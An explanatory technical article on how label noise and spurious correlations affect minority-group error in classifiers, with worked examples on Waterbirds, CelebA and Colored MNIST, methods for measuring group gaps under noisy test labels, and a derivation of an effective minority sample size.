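# Does collecting more data reduce minority-group error under label noise?

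## Groups, spurious correlation, label noise and four ways to add data

A spurious correlation is a link between a label and an incidental feature that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. Most photographs of ducks and gulls show water, so a program trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds can score well by detecting water, but it then fails on a duck in a forest. Label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, can make this failure worse. The practical question is whether collecting more data, the obvious remedy, would reduce the error on ducks in forests.

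More data of the same kind helps if two conditions hold, both of which can be checked. The bird's features must predict the recorded labels better than the background does across the whole training set, and most labels in the rare groups must be correct. If both conditions hold, the problem is too few rare examples. A larger training set adds more of them, though slowly when they make up one example in a hundred. If either condition fails, a classifier would keep using the background even with unlimited data.

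Published results are mixed. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, simulated a noisy training set with a strong spurious correlation and found that adding data lowered all the test errors. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reports a case where a large training set did not prevent failure. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green, ordinary training on tens of thousands of images gave 17.1% accuracy when the link between colour and label was reversed, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

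### Groups, errors and features

A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, the definition used in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). For example, two kinds of bird on two backgrounds make four groups. In the majority groups the attribute agrees with the label (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and in the minority groups it does not. The share of training examples whose attribute agrees with the true label is γ (gamma), so the minority share is 1−γ.

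The worst-group error is the highest error rate among the groups:

worst-group error = max over groups g of P(prediction is wrong | g)

The classifier's error on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of its group errors, so it can never exceed the worst-group error. Worst-group error is therefore useful when the mixture the classifier will be used on is unknown. The gap is minority error minus majority error. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses "generalization gap" for something else, the difference between test and training performance.

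A core feature, which Qiao and Low call an invariant feature, predicts the label in every group, as the shape of a bird's bill does. A spurious feature, such as blue water, predicts the label in the training data as a whole but not in the minority groups. Most inputs also contain many nuisance features, which are details that are unrelated to the task and vary between examples.

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The goal is to find the classifier with the lowest average loss over the n training examples, where the loss is a penalty for poor predictions. Every example has equal weight in that average, so a group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight.

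### Noise in the labels, and two kinds of shift

The recorded label is the one in the dataset, and it may differ from the true label. Under symmetric noise, each label flips with the same probability η (eta), regardless of group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also allows a separate rate η_g for each group g. With two classes, a recorded label in group g is then correct with probability 1−η_g.

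The overall noise rate can be modest even when the rate in a small group is high. If 60% of the labels are wrong in a group that holds 1% of the data, those errors add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. Jo and colleagues tested noise confined to the minority groups, at rates up to 60%.

Symmetric noise also sharply reduces worst-group accuracy. In their Waterbirds experiments, Jo and colleagues flipped training labels at random and then applied Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss using the group label of every training example. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% with no added noise to 72.9% at η = 0.1 and 52.2% at η = 0.3.

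Labels can be noisy even when annotators are careful. Qiao and Low point out that an input may lack the information needed to determine its label, as when a photograph crops out the bird's bill. No classifier can label such inputs correctly every time, and they affect training much as flipped labels do.

Under a subpopulation shift, the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. For example, a classifier trained mostly on waterbirds over water might be tested on equal numbers of waterbirds over water and over land. Under a domain shift, the test data come from a source absent from training, such as a camera at a new site with different scenery. Worst-group error is an upper bound on average error under any subpopulation shift among the known groups, but not under a domain shift, because the new images may belong to none of those groups.

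### Three benchmark datasets

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs in CUB, a collection labelled by species, and pasting them onto land or water scenes. They placed 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. In Colored MNIST, the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with colour as the spurious attribute.

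| Dataset | Group | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| Colored MNIST (50,000 images) | Colour agrees with recorded label | about 42,500 | 85% |
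| | Colour disagrees with recorded label | about 7,500 | 15% |

Papers number the groups in the Waterbirds rows differently. Jo and colleagues start from landbirds on land, and Qiao and Low from waterbirds on water, so carrying a group number from one paper to the other swaps the two minority groups. The smallest training group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images, and the other minority group, landbirds on water, has 184. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the same counts, and the dataset's construction confirms them, since each minority group is 5% of its class (1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds). The test set has 642 waterbirds on each background.

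Ordinary training does badly on test images from the same group as those 56. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network that fitted every Waterbirds training image. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with groups weighted by their share of the training set, but its accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

CelebA does not fit the majority and minority scheme neatly. If "blond" is paired with "woman" and "not blond" with "man", non-blond women break the pattern even though they are the largest group, and γ is only 0.55. Researchers therefore treat only blond men as the minority. Blond men make up 5.7% of the blond training examples, and their number is a better indicator of the task's difficulty than γ.

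The size of Colored MNIST varies between papers. The table follows *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), which gives 25,000 images for each of the two training sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) has 30,000 for each, and Jo and colleagues use 30,000 in all. The original design flips a quarter of the labels, then makes the colour disagree with the resulting label 20% of the time in one source and 10% in the other, which yields the 7,500 exceptions. Colored MNIST has more than a hundred times as many exceptions as Waterbirds has waterbirds on land, yet ordinary training fails on it more completely, so the number of minority examples cannot be the only factor.

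### A training set of 1,000 examples

Real datasets differ in too many ways at once to isolate the effect of size. A simpler case has n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, which means 990 majority examples and 10 minority examples. These are the values in the simulation by Qiao and Low, who gave each example 5 core features, 5 spurious features and 3,000 nuisance features. (In a random draw the minority count would vary, and 7 or 13 would be unremarkable. Fixing it at 10 keeps the arithmetic clean.)

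Suppose the labels carry symmetric noise at one of four rates. The expected counts are as follows.

| η | Minority, label right | Minority, label wrong | Majority, label wrong | Apparent minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 108 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 247.5 | 255 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 396 | 402 |

The last column counts the apparent minority group, which is every example that looks like a minority example judging by its recorded label. For instance, a landbird on land that is mislabeled "waterbird" looks the same in the records as a waterbird on land. At η = 0.1, there are 99 such mislabeled examples and 9 correctly labeled minority examples.

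With clean labels, ten minority examples were enough for the classifier in the simulation to handle new ones almost perfectly. As Qiao and Low added label noise, the minority error rose much more than the majority error.

### Why training tends towards small weights

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts one of two classes from the sign of the sum. We write w for the list of weights and ‖w‖ for its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With 3,010 features and 1,000 examples, infinitely many choices of w fit every recorded label, including the wrong ones. A model with this much capacity is called overparameterised. The training procedure determines which of these choices the model learns.

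Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out the answer in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They studied gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, on logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the weights after t steps take the form

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows at most as log log t

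where ŵ is the w with the smallest ‖w‖² such that yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i. The weights grow without limit, but their direction settles on that of ŵ.

This happens because an example's loss shrinks roughly exponentially with its score once the example is on the correct side of the boundary. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the updates, and w becomes a combination of those few examples. The result is the max-margin solution, the boundary that is as far as possible from the closest training examples. It is also the smallest-norm solution, because an example with a score of exactly 1 is 1/‖w‖ away from the boundary, so a smaller norm means a wider margin.

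The direction in the theorem converges very slowly, with an error that typically shrinks as 1/log t, and other training procedures, such as Adam, tend toward a different direction. *Position* (2026) notes that later work extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. For the large pretrained networks used on photographs, the result is only a guide to what may happen.

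Of the 1,000 examples with clean labels, a classifier that relies on the spurious features gets 990 right. It can fit the other 10, which correspond to the ducks in forests, only by memorising them, that is, by using nuisance details peculiar to each one. With 3,000 random nuisance features, the details of any two examples are almost unrelated, so memorising one example barely affects the classifier's output on the rest. Memorising doesn't help with new examples, and each memorised example adds a roughly constant amount to ‖w‖².

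A classifier that relies on the core features has no examples to memorise here, but it may need larger weights on those features if they are subtler than the background. Qiao and Low compare the total weight each classifier needs for its features and for memorisation. Gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the smaller total. Doubling the training set without changing the mix raises the number of examples the spurious classifier must memorise from 10 to 20, while the core classifier still has none, so the comparison becomes more favourable to the core features. Label noise weakens this effect because the core classifier must then memorise wrong labels too, and the difference between the two totals shrinks to the weight needed to memorise n(1−γ)(1−2η) examples, the effective minority sample.

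Qiao and Low acknowledge that the comparison is a simplification. A classifier that mixes spurious and core features can have a smaller norm than one that uses only one kind. They also assume that spurious features need smaller weights than core features. This is plausible when the spurious feature is colour and the core feature is digit shape, but doubtful on CelebA, where gender may be harder to read from a portrait than blond hair.

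### Four meanings of "more data"

Same-mix data are new examples with the same group shares and label noise as the old. At γ = 0.99, another 1,000 examples include 990 from the majority group and 10 from the minority group. A team gets same-mix data by continuing its existing collection process, and this is the case Qiao and Low simulate.

Adding only minority examples changes the mix. Ten more, provided that someone can find them, bring the minority count to 20 in a set of 1,010 and lower γ to 0.98. Reaching the same count with same-mix data would take 1,000 more examples. Searching by recorded label will mostly turn up mislabeled majority examples: at η = 0.1, only 9 of the 108 candidates are minority examples with correct labels.

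Data from new sources may bring backgrounds, cameras and annotators that the old data lacked. Qiao and Low suggest, but did not test, that this could help even ordinary training, because a classifier would have to learn a different spurious rule for each source, and together these rules might become harder to learn than the core features. A new source can also change both γ and η, which makes its effect harder to predict than that of a same-mix batch.

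Correcting labels lowers the noise rate η and leaves the number of examples n unchanged. Waterbirds uses bird images from CUB, and *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) puts the error rate of CUB's species labels at about 4%. Many of these errors are harmless in Waterbirds, because a gull labeled as another species of gull is still a waterbird, but others confuse landbirds with waterbirds. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds labeled as waterbirds, corrected those labels, and removed images that contained both kinds of bird. Ordinary training then reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported in 2019.

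Correct labels may not explain all of the 20-point rise, which came without any new photographs. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues made two changes at once, and their baseline came from another team's training run. If they also cleaned the test images, part of the improvement may reflect an easier test.

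## Measuring the gap when the test labels are also wrong

Wrong test labels can change a classifier's score, so they can hide a gap between groups, exaggerate it, or create one where none exists. Before paying for more training data, a team needs to know that the gap is real and that too little data is causing it. The cause is easier to explain if we first assume that the test labels are correct.

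### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. They studied groups of people, such as men and women in an income dataset. One of their measures is the false-negative rate among women, the share of high-earning women whom the classifier puts in the lower income bracket. This rate covers only people with the same label and the same attribute, so it is a group error in the same sense as the error on waterbirds photographed on land.

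Imagine many training sets of the same size n, with one classifier trained on each. For a test input x, the optimal prediction is the label that is most often right for inputs with those features. The main prediction is the majority vote of the classifiers. The three quantities are then:

noise N(x) = probability that the optimal prediction is wrong

bias B(x) = 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal prediction, otherwise 0

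variance V(x) = share of the classifiers that disagree with the main prediction

Photographs that crop out the bird's bill add to noise in this sense. The expected error at x is

error(x) = c_n N(x) + B(x) + c_v V(x)

where c_v is 1 if the main prediction is optimal and −1 if it is not, and c_n is 2p − 1, with p the share of classifiers that make the optimal prediction. Averaging each term over a group gives that group's noise, bias and variance, and the gap is the sum of three differences:

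gap = (N_min − N_maj) + (B_min − B_maj) + (V_min − V_maj)

The minus sign in c_v matters most for minority groups. A photograph of a duck in a forest, for example, may show the bird clearly, so that the noise is zero. If 80% of the classifiers call it a waterbird, the bias is 0, the variance is 0.2 and the expected error is 20%. If only 30% do, the bias is 1, the variance is 0.3 and the expected error is 1 − 0.3 = 70%. Variance lowers the error in the second case because the dissenting classifiers are right. If more data only made the classifiers agree with each other, the error would fall towards 0 in the first case and rise towards 100% in the second.

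Variance usually shrinks as n grows, because classifiers trained on larger samples resemble each other more. The noise N(x) depends on the features and labels, so it stays the same. Bias is less predictable. Chen and colleagues assume that for large n each group's error follows a curve αn^(−β) + δ, where the floor δ combines the noise with whatever bias remains with unlimited data. Some of the bias at n = 1,000 may disappear as n grows. The main prediction might follow the background when the training set has 10 minority examples and the bird when it has 200, because each extra minority example increases the training loss from relying on the background. More data may therefore still correct the prediction for a duck that nearly every classifier gets wrong today.

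The gap between majority and minority error can widen even when both errors fall. If the majority error falls from 10% to 2% and the minority error falls from 30% to 25%, the gap widens from 20 percentage points to 23.

Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between the groups, a classifier can have equal expected error in both only if it receives new information or has more bias or variance than the optimal classifier. For the gap to be zero, differences in bias and variance must cancel the difference in noise, but the optimal classifier has no bias or variance. Equalising errors without new information therefore requires making worse predictions than the features allow. They consider this hard to justify in medicine and recommend measuring additional variables instead. For birds, that might mean taking a second photograph from another angle.

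Variance is fairly easy to estimate by retraining on resampled training sets and counting how often the classifiers disagree. Separating bias from noise is much harder for inputs as complex as photographs, and no method is guaranteed to do it without assumptions about the data. A practical substitute is to show the misclassified images to an expert. If the expert can name the birds, the images contain enough information to identify them, and noise is not the main problem.

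### Income, intensive care and book reviews

The Adult dataset holds census records with a label for whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, on 32,561 of these records and left gender out of the features. The false-negative rate was 44.8% for women and 38.8% for men. They then varied the training set size, averaging over 50 random splits, and found that going from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the false-negative gap by 40%. From fitted curves, they estimated that the gap would level off near 4 percentage points with unlimited data from the same source.

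False positives, people wrongly placed in the higher bracket, occurred at a rate of 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women. This 7.8-point gap was already close to its estimated limit of about 8 points, so the additional records that would narrow the other gap would not narrow this one. Men also had the higher overall error, although women were only a third of the dataset, so the smaller group does not always have the higher error.

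These limits are rough. On a single test split, the margins that Chen and colleagues give for the two false-negative rates combine to about 7 points, more than the 6-point gap itself. Their noise estimates for men also conflict, so at least one is wrong. A nearest-neighbour method, which checks how often similar records have different labels, put the noise between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women, which would explain a lasting gap. But a second method gave an upper limit of 4% for men.

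Breaking the results down by occupation was more informative. Among executives and managers, the false-negative rate was 41.2% for women and 15.7% for men, compared with 54.3% and 46.1% in all other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available variables may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women. If so, a finer breakdown of managerial jobs would help more than additional records of the same kind.

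The second study predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. Error differed between the five ethnic groups, and some of the differences shrank as the training set grew. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only about 3% of the sample and white patients were the largest group. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups, and the learning curves suggested that adding more patients would not reduce error much. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories for these patients.

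In the third study, Chen and colleagues predicted the rating in a book review from its text. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for these reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. Adding reviews in the existing proportions lowered both errors but left a gap between them. In a separate test, they held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that adding only minority examples can eliminate a gap that remains when data is added in the existing proportions.

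The fitted curves for book reviews had floors of 0.0011 and 0.0013, which Chen and colleagues took to mean that noise contributed almost nothing to the gap. Taken literally, though, floors this low imply that a model with unlimited data could predict a rating from a review almost perfectly, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues warn that floors are difficult to estimate from samples of practical size. They also treated the recorded labels as correct and did not add a spurious feature, so the studies show what a shortage of data looks like without label noise.

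### Wrong labels in groups that are known

Suppose next that some test labels are wrong but every example's true group is known. This happens when researchers flip test labels on purpose and keep a record of the original groups. A classifier with true error e then appears to be wrong in two situations: when it is wrong and the recorded label is right, or when it is right and the recorded label is wrong. If flips occur independently of the classifier's mistakes, the measured error is

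e(1−η) + (1−e)η = η + (1−2η)e

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives a formula for any number of classes, and this is the two-class case. The η at the front is the same in both groups and cancels when we subtract the errors, so the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1−2η. At η = 0.25, true errors of 5% and 40% become measured errors of 27.5% and 45%, so the measured gap is 17.5 points instead of 35.

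If the noise rate η is known, dividing the measured gap by 1−2η recovers the true gap, but the estimate is less precise. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculated how many noisily labeled test examples are needed to match one correctly labeled example, and found the number surprisingly low at realistic noise rates. For a classifier with 20% true error, a standard variance calculation gives about 1.9 noisy examples per clean one at η = 0.1, and 5.7 at η = 0.25.

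Toner and Storkey also proved that this kind of noise does not change which of several classifiers has the lowest error. So, apart from sampling error, if the measured error within a group defined by true labels falls as the training set grows, the true error falls too, even if the measured value is wrong.

The formula fails when annotators and classifiers make the same mistakes, as they often do. An annotator who glances at a duck in a forest may call it a landbird because of the trees, just as the classifier does, and the classifier's wrong answer is then scored as correct. Lam and Stork derived bounds for such cases. The simplest follow from counting. If the measured error is m, the true error lies between |m − η| and m + η. With η = 0.1, a measured error of 20% means a true error of 12.5% if the mistakes are independent. Without that assumption, the true error could be anywhere from 10%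 to 30%.

Noise rates that differ between groups can reverse the measured gap as well as shrink it. Suppose the majority's test labels are all correct and its error is 10%, while the minority has a true error of 5% and 10% of its labels are wrong. The minority's measured error is 14%, so its error looks higher than the majority's when it is actually lower. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) describes the same reversal in predictions of reoffending by white and Black defendants. Equal measured errors don't guarantee equal true errors either. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that a classifier can satisfy a fairness requirement on the recorded labels while violating it on the true ones.

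Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, tested the effect of equal noise rates by flipping up to 30% of test labels at random while keeping each model fixed. Calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest on every dataset. Part of this difference may come from using percentages, since the same absolute change is a larger percentage of a smaller starting value. Flipping a fraction η of labels in every group raises a group's error rate e by η(1−2e), so the error rate rises less in a group with high error than in one with low error.

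### Groups fixed by recorded labels

Most teams don't know the true groups, so they sort test images by background and recorded label. A wrong label therefore also puts the image in the wrong group.

Toner and Storkey illustrate the problem with eight images that a web search returned for "chihuahua", four of which show muffins. A classifier that identifies every image correctly scores 50%, because all eight are labeled as dogs. In the apparent minority group, mislabeled majority examples correspond to the muffins, and they can greatly outnumber the real minority examples.

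In a test set with the same mix as the running example, the apparent minority group at η = 0.25 consists of 247.5 mislabeled majority examples and 7.5 real minority examples. A perfect classifier predicts the true label for all 255, but 247.5 of those predictions don't match the recorded labels, so its measured error is 97%. A classifier that looks only at the background has a measured error of 100%, because the background doesn't match the recorded label on any image in this group. Measured error on this group is therefore only three percentage points lower for a perfect classifier than for one that ignores the bird.

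The share of mislabeled majority examples in the apparent minority group, which is also a perfect classifier's measured error there, is

γη / [γη + (1−γ)(1−η)]

| η | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 16% | 1% |
| 0.04 | 80% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 68% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 86% | 25% |

Half of the group is mislabeled once η equals the minority share. If the minority is 1% of the data, this takes a label error rate of only 1%, which would be a good result for most annotation projects.

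Contamination also distorts the trend. If e_min and e_maj are the true errors and q is the mislabeled share from the table, the measured error in the apparent minority group is

(1−q)e_min + q(1−e_maj)

With q near 1, this is roughly one minus the majority error. When more training data lowers the majority error from 10% to 5%, the measured minority error rises by almost 5 points at η = 0.25. A team could conclude that the new data had hurt the minority, even though the true minority error had not changed. The same contamination affects training methods that balance groups by recorded label.

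As the last column of the table shows, the measured gap equals the true gap under symmetric noise if the test set has as many minority examples as majority examples, because both apparent groups are then equally contaminated. Balancing the backgrounds within each class makes the two groups equal in size, and the Waterbirds test set is balanced this way. Besides the 642 waterbirds on each background, *Mind the GAP* lists 2,255 landbirds on each.

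That protects the gap between the pooled minority and majority groups but not the worst-group error. If 10% of the Waterbirds test labels were flipped at random, the images labeled as waterbirds on land would consist of about 578 real ones and 226 mislabeled landbirds, so a perfect classifier would have a measured error of 28% in that group.

How the noise arises also matters. In Colored MNIST, the digits were coloured after the labels were flipped, so mislabeled digits are equally common among images whose colour agrees with the label and images whose colour doesn't. A classifier that reads every digit correctly therefore has a measured error of 25% in both groups. Real photographs are more like the running example, because the background was there before anyone labeled them.

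Checking labels by hand is the most reliable remedy, and it can take little work if annotators concentrate on the apparent minority group. In the running example at η = 0.1, that group contains 108 of the 1,000 images, including 9 of the 10 true minority examples. The tenth is mislabeled and is among the other 892 images. Some training methods require this work anyway. For example, the method that Jo and colleagues propose needs a validation set with clean labels and known groups.

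### Too few test examples

Correct labels still leave the problem of small numbers. The standard error of an error rate e measured on m examples is

√(e(1−e)/m)

A 20% error rate measured on 50 examples has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 9% to 31%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

| Test group | Examples | Standard error at 20% error |
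|---|---|---|
| Minority in the running example | 10 | 12.6 points |
| Blond men in CelebA | 180 | 3.0 points |
| Waterbirds on land in Waterbirds | 642 | 1.6 points |
| Landbirds on water in Waterbirds | 2,255 | 0.8 points |

A large test set can still contain very small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a diabetes dataset with 5,000 test patients, of whom only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. The paper proposes a regression that draws on related groups, and it reports reliable estimates for groups of fewer than 25.

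Using data from other groups to estimate a group's average can distort the gap being measured. *SureMap* (2024) compares separate group averages with a pooled estimate that assigns the overall average to every group. The pooled estimate varies much less from sample to sample, but it sets every gap to zero, so it is biased unless the groups really are equal. Methods between the two are likely to pull the estimate for an unusual minority group towards the rest and understate its gap.

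Reporting the worst group's measured error tends to overstate how badly that group does, because chance makes some groups look worse than others. Suppose four groups all have a true error of 20%, and the test set has 50 examples of each. The highest of the four measured errors will average about 26%. The gap between the highest and lowest will average nearly 12 points, even though the true gap is zero.

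Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six of the summary measures they examined, including the difference between the best and worst groups. The bootstrap, a common way to compute an interval, recalculates the measure on random resamples of the test data. This increased the bias, because resampling adds random variation to that already in the test data. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance between groups contained the true value of zero. Lum and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts both sources of variation, and its intervals contained the true value in 93% or more of the simulations. On the Adult data, apparent differences in true-positive rates between racial groups and between age groups were no longer statistically significant after the correction.

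That correction applies to the variance between groups and does not directly fix a worst-group figure. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) notes that worst-group accuracy tends to fall as the number of groups grows, and suggests averaging the three worst groups instead. This makes sense with 64 groups but not with four, where the average would include all but one. A simpler method for a few groups is to split the test set in two, find the worst group on one half, and measure its error on the other.

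More test examples reduce sampling error but not contamination. In a simulation with uncertain group assignments, *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) found that a larger sample narrowed the error bars but left the bias unchanged. The paper predicts that sampling error will be the larger problem for groups that make up less than 1% of a sample. With spurious correlations, contamination can be the larger problem. A perfect classifier's measured error of 97% at η = 0.25 has a standard error of only about 1 point, so a larger test set would make the estimate more precise but still wrong.

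### The order of the checks

Labels come first, since every later figure depends on them, and retraining comes last because it is usually the most expensive step.

1. Have experts relabel all the apparent minority test examples and a random sample of the rest, without showing them the recorded labels. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen labels turn out to be wrong, η is about 0.1, give or take 2 points.
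2. Count the confirmed minority examples. At 20% error, about 180 are needed for a standard error of 3 points. If there are only nine, look for more test examples before drawing any conclusion about the training set.
3. Calculate the gap on the confirmed labels, with an interval. Chen and colleagues use a standard test that adds the squared standard errors of the two groups, and advise methods designed for small samples when the groups are small. If the interval includes zero, the next purchase should be test data.
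4. Retrain on several resampled training sets of the same size and look at the minority examples that the classifiers get wrong. Disagreement between the classifiers points to variance. If they agree on the wrong answer, ask whether an expert could label the image from what it shows: if not, the team needs better images or new variables.
5. Retrain on random subsets of different sizes and plot each group's error against n, which gives a basis for forecasting what a larger training set would do.

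## How label noise reduces the useful minority sample

If 10% of labels are wrong, a training set with 10 minority examples has about 9 with correct labels. Qiao and Low's analysis gives an effective minority sample of only 8. This number compares how much two rival classifiers would have to memorise and doesn't predict the minority error.

### What each classifier must memorise

Both classifiers in the comparison fit every recorded label. The core classifier uses core features, the spurious classifier uses spurious features, and both also use nuisance features. Each has to memorise the examples whose recorded label contradicts its main features.

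Qiao and Low assume that the core features identify the true label perfectly, so the core classifier memorises only the ηn mislabeled examples.

The spurious classifier goes wrong on minority examples with correct labels and on majority examples with wrong labels. Their combined number is

n[(1−γ)(1−η) + γη] = n[1−γ + (2γ−1)η]

Subtracting ηn gives the number of extra examples that the spurious classifier must memorise:

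n[1−γ + (2γ−1)η] − ηn = n(1−γ)(1−2η)

The running example at η = 0.1 shows where the factor 1−2η comes from.

| Kind of example | Number | Core classifier memorises it | Spurious classifier memorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, label right | 891 | no | no |
| Majority, label wrong | 99 | yes | yes |
| Minority, label right | 9 | no | yes |
| Minority, label wrong | 1 | yes | no |
| Total to memorise | | 100 | 108 |

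Both classifiers fit the same 891 majority examples and memorise the same 99, so only the minority examples separate them. A duck in a forest favours the core classifier if it is labeled "waterbird" and the spurious one if it is labeled "landbird". The effective minority sample is therefore the number of correctly labeled minority examples minus the number of mislabeled ones, here 9 − 1 = 8. Changing one minority label from correct to wrong lowers this count by two.

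The formula for measured error under symmetric noise, η + (1−2η)e, leads to the same count, where η is the noise rate and e is the classifier's true error. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) proves that the formula holds for every classifier. The core classifier has a true error of 0 and the spurious classifier has a true error of 1−γ, so their error rates on recorded labels differ by (1−γ)(1−2η). The rates are 10% and 10.8% at η = 0.1, and 40% and 40.2% at η = 0.4.

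### The theorem and its proof

Training favours the classifier with the smaller norm, so the next step is to turn these counts into norms. Let S_core be the sum of the squared weights that the core classifier puts on core features, and S_spu the sum that the spurious classifier puts on spurious features. Let C be the average amount that memorising one example adds to ‖w‖². Theorem 4.2 in Qiao and Low's paper then states:

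if S_core − S_spu ≥ n(1−γ)(1−2η)C, then with high probability ‖w_core‖ ≥ ‖w_spu‖

Here w_core and w_spu are the full weight vectors of the two classifiers. When the condition holds, the core classifier has the larger norm and training will not converge to it.

The proof adds up the squared weights. Because the nuisance features of different examples are almost unrelated, the costs of memorising them simply add:

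‖w_core‖² ≈ S_core + ηnC

‖w_spu‖² ≈ S_spu + n[1−γ + (2γ−1)η]C

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

‖w_core‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≈ S_core − S_spu − n(1−γ)(1−2η)C

The right-hand side is positive or zero exactly when the theorem's condition holds. The "high probability" qualifier accounts for random variation in the nuisance features. This variation shrinks as the number of nuisance features grows. With 3,000 of them, the sum of their squares varies by only about 3% from one example to the next.

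S_core − S_spu is the handicap of the core features, the extra weight they need. It depends mainly on the features, so it stays roughly constant as the training set grows, while the memorisation term grows in proportion to n. The two are equal at

n = (S_core − S_spu) / [(1−γ)(1−2η)C]

The core classifier has a smaller norm than the spurious classifier only above the break-even size. Label noise at rate η multiplies that size by 1/(1−2η).

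The last column below gives the training set size that would bring the effective minority sample back to 10, assuming same-mix data.

| η | Core classifier memorises | Spurious classifier memorises | Effective minority sample | n for an effective sample of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 108 | 8 | 1,250 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 255 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 402 | 2 | 5,000 |

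Each added minority example raises the useful minority count by 1−2η on average, and majority examples add nothing. At η = 0.25, adding 10 minority examples would therefore restore the count as well as adding 1,000 examples with the original mix. At η = 0.4, restoring it would take 40 minority examples or 4,000 with the original mix.

The count changes, and can turn negative, if the core features are imperfect or if the minority has its own noise rate.

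### The cost of memorising one example

The break-even size also depends on C, which is described as a constant but depends on how the classifier memorises an example. To memorise an example, a classifier adds β times that example's nuisance features to its weights, with the sign of the recorded label. If R is the sum of the squares of those features, the example's own score rises by βR and ‖w‖² rises by β²R. Qiao and Low's lemma therefore gives C = β²R, but it leaves the value of β open. If β were fixed, C would increase with R. C should instead decrease as R grows, because an example with more distinctive details is easier to single out.

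The margin requirement determines β. In the smallest-norm problem, every training example must have a score of at least 1 on the side of its recorded label. Suppose the main features give every example a score of 1, which is on the wrong side for the examples that need memorising. The nuisance features must then contribute 2, so βR = 2 and

C = β²R = 4/R

The 4 depends on the score assumed for the main features, but C is inversely proportional to R whatever that score is. Sagawa and colleagues found the same relationship in their 2020 analysis. They showed that the squared norm of a spurious classifier is at most a constant plus a term proportional to the number of minority examples divided by R.

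For example, suppose the handicap S_core − S_spu is 2 and R is 20, so C = 0.2. At γ = 0.99, the break-even size is 1,000 with clean labels and 2,000 at η = 0.25. If R doubles to 40, C falls to 0.1 and the two sizes rise to 2,000 and 4,000, because more data is needed when memorisation is easier.

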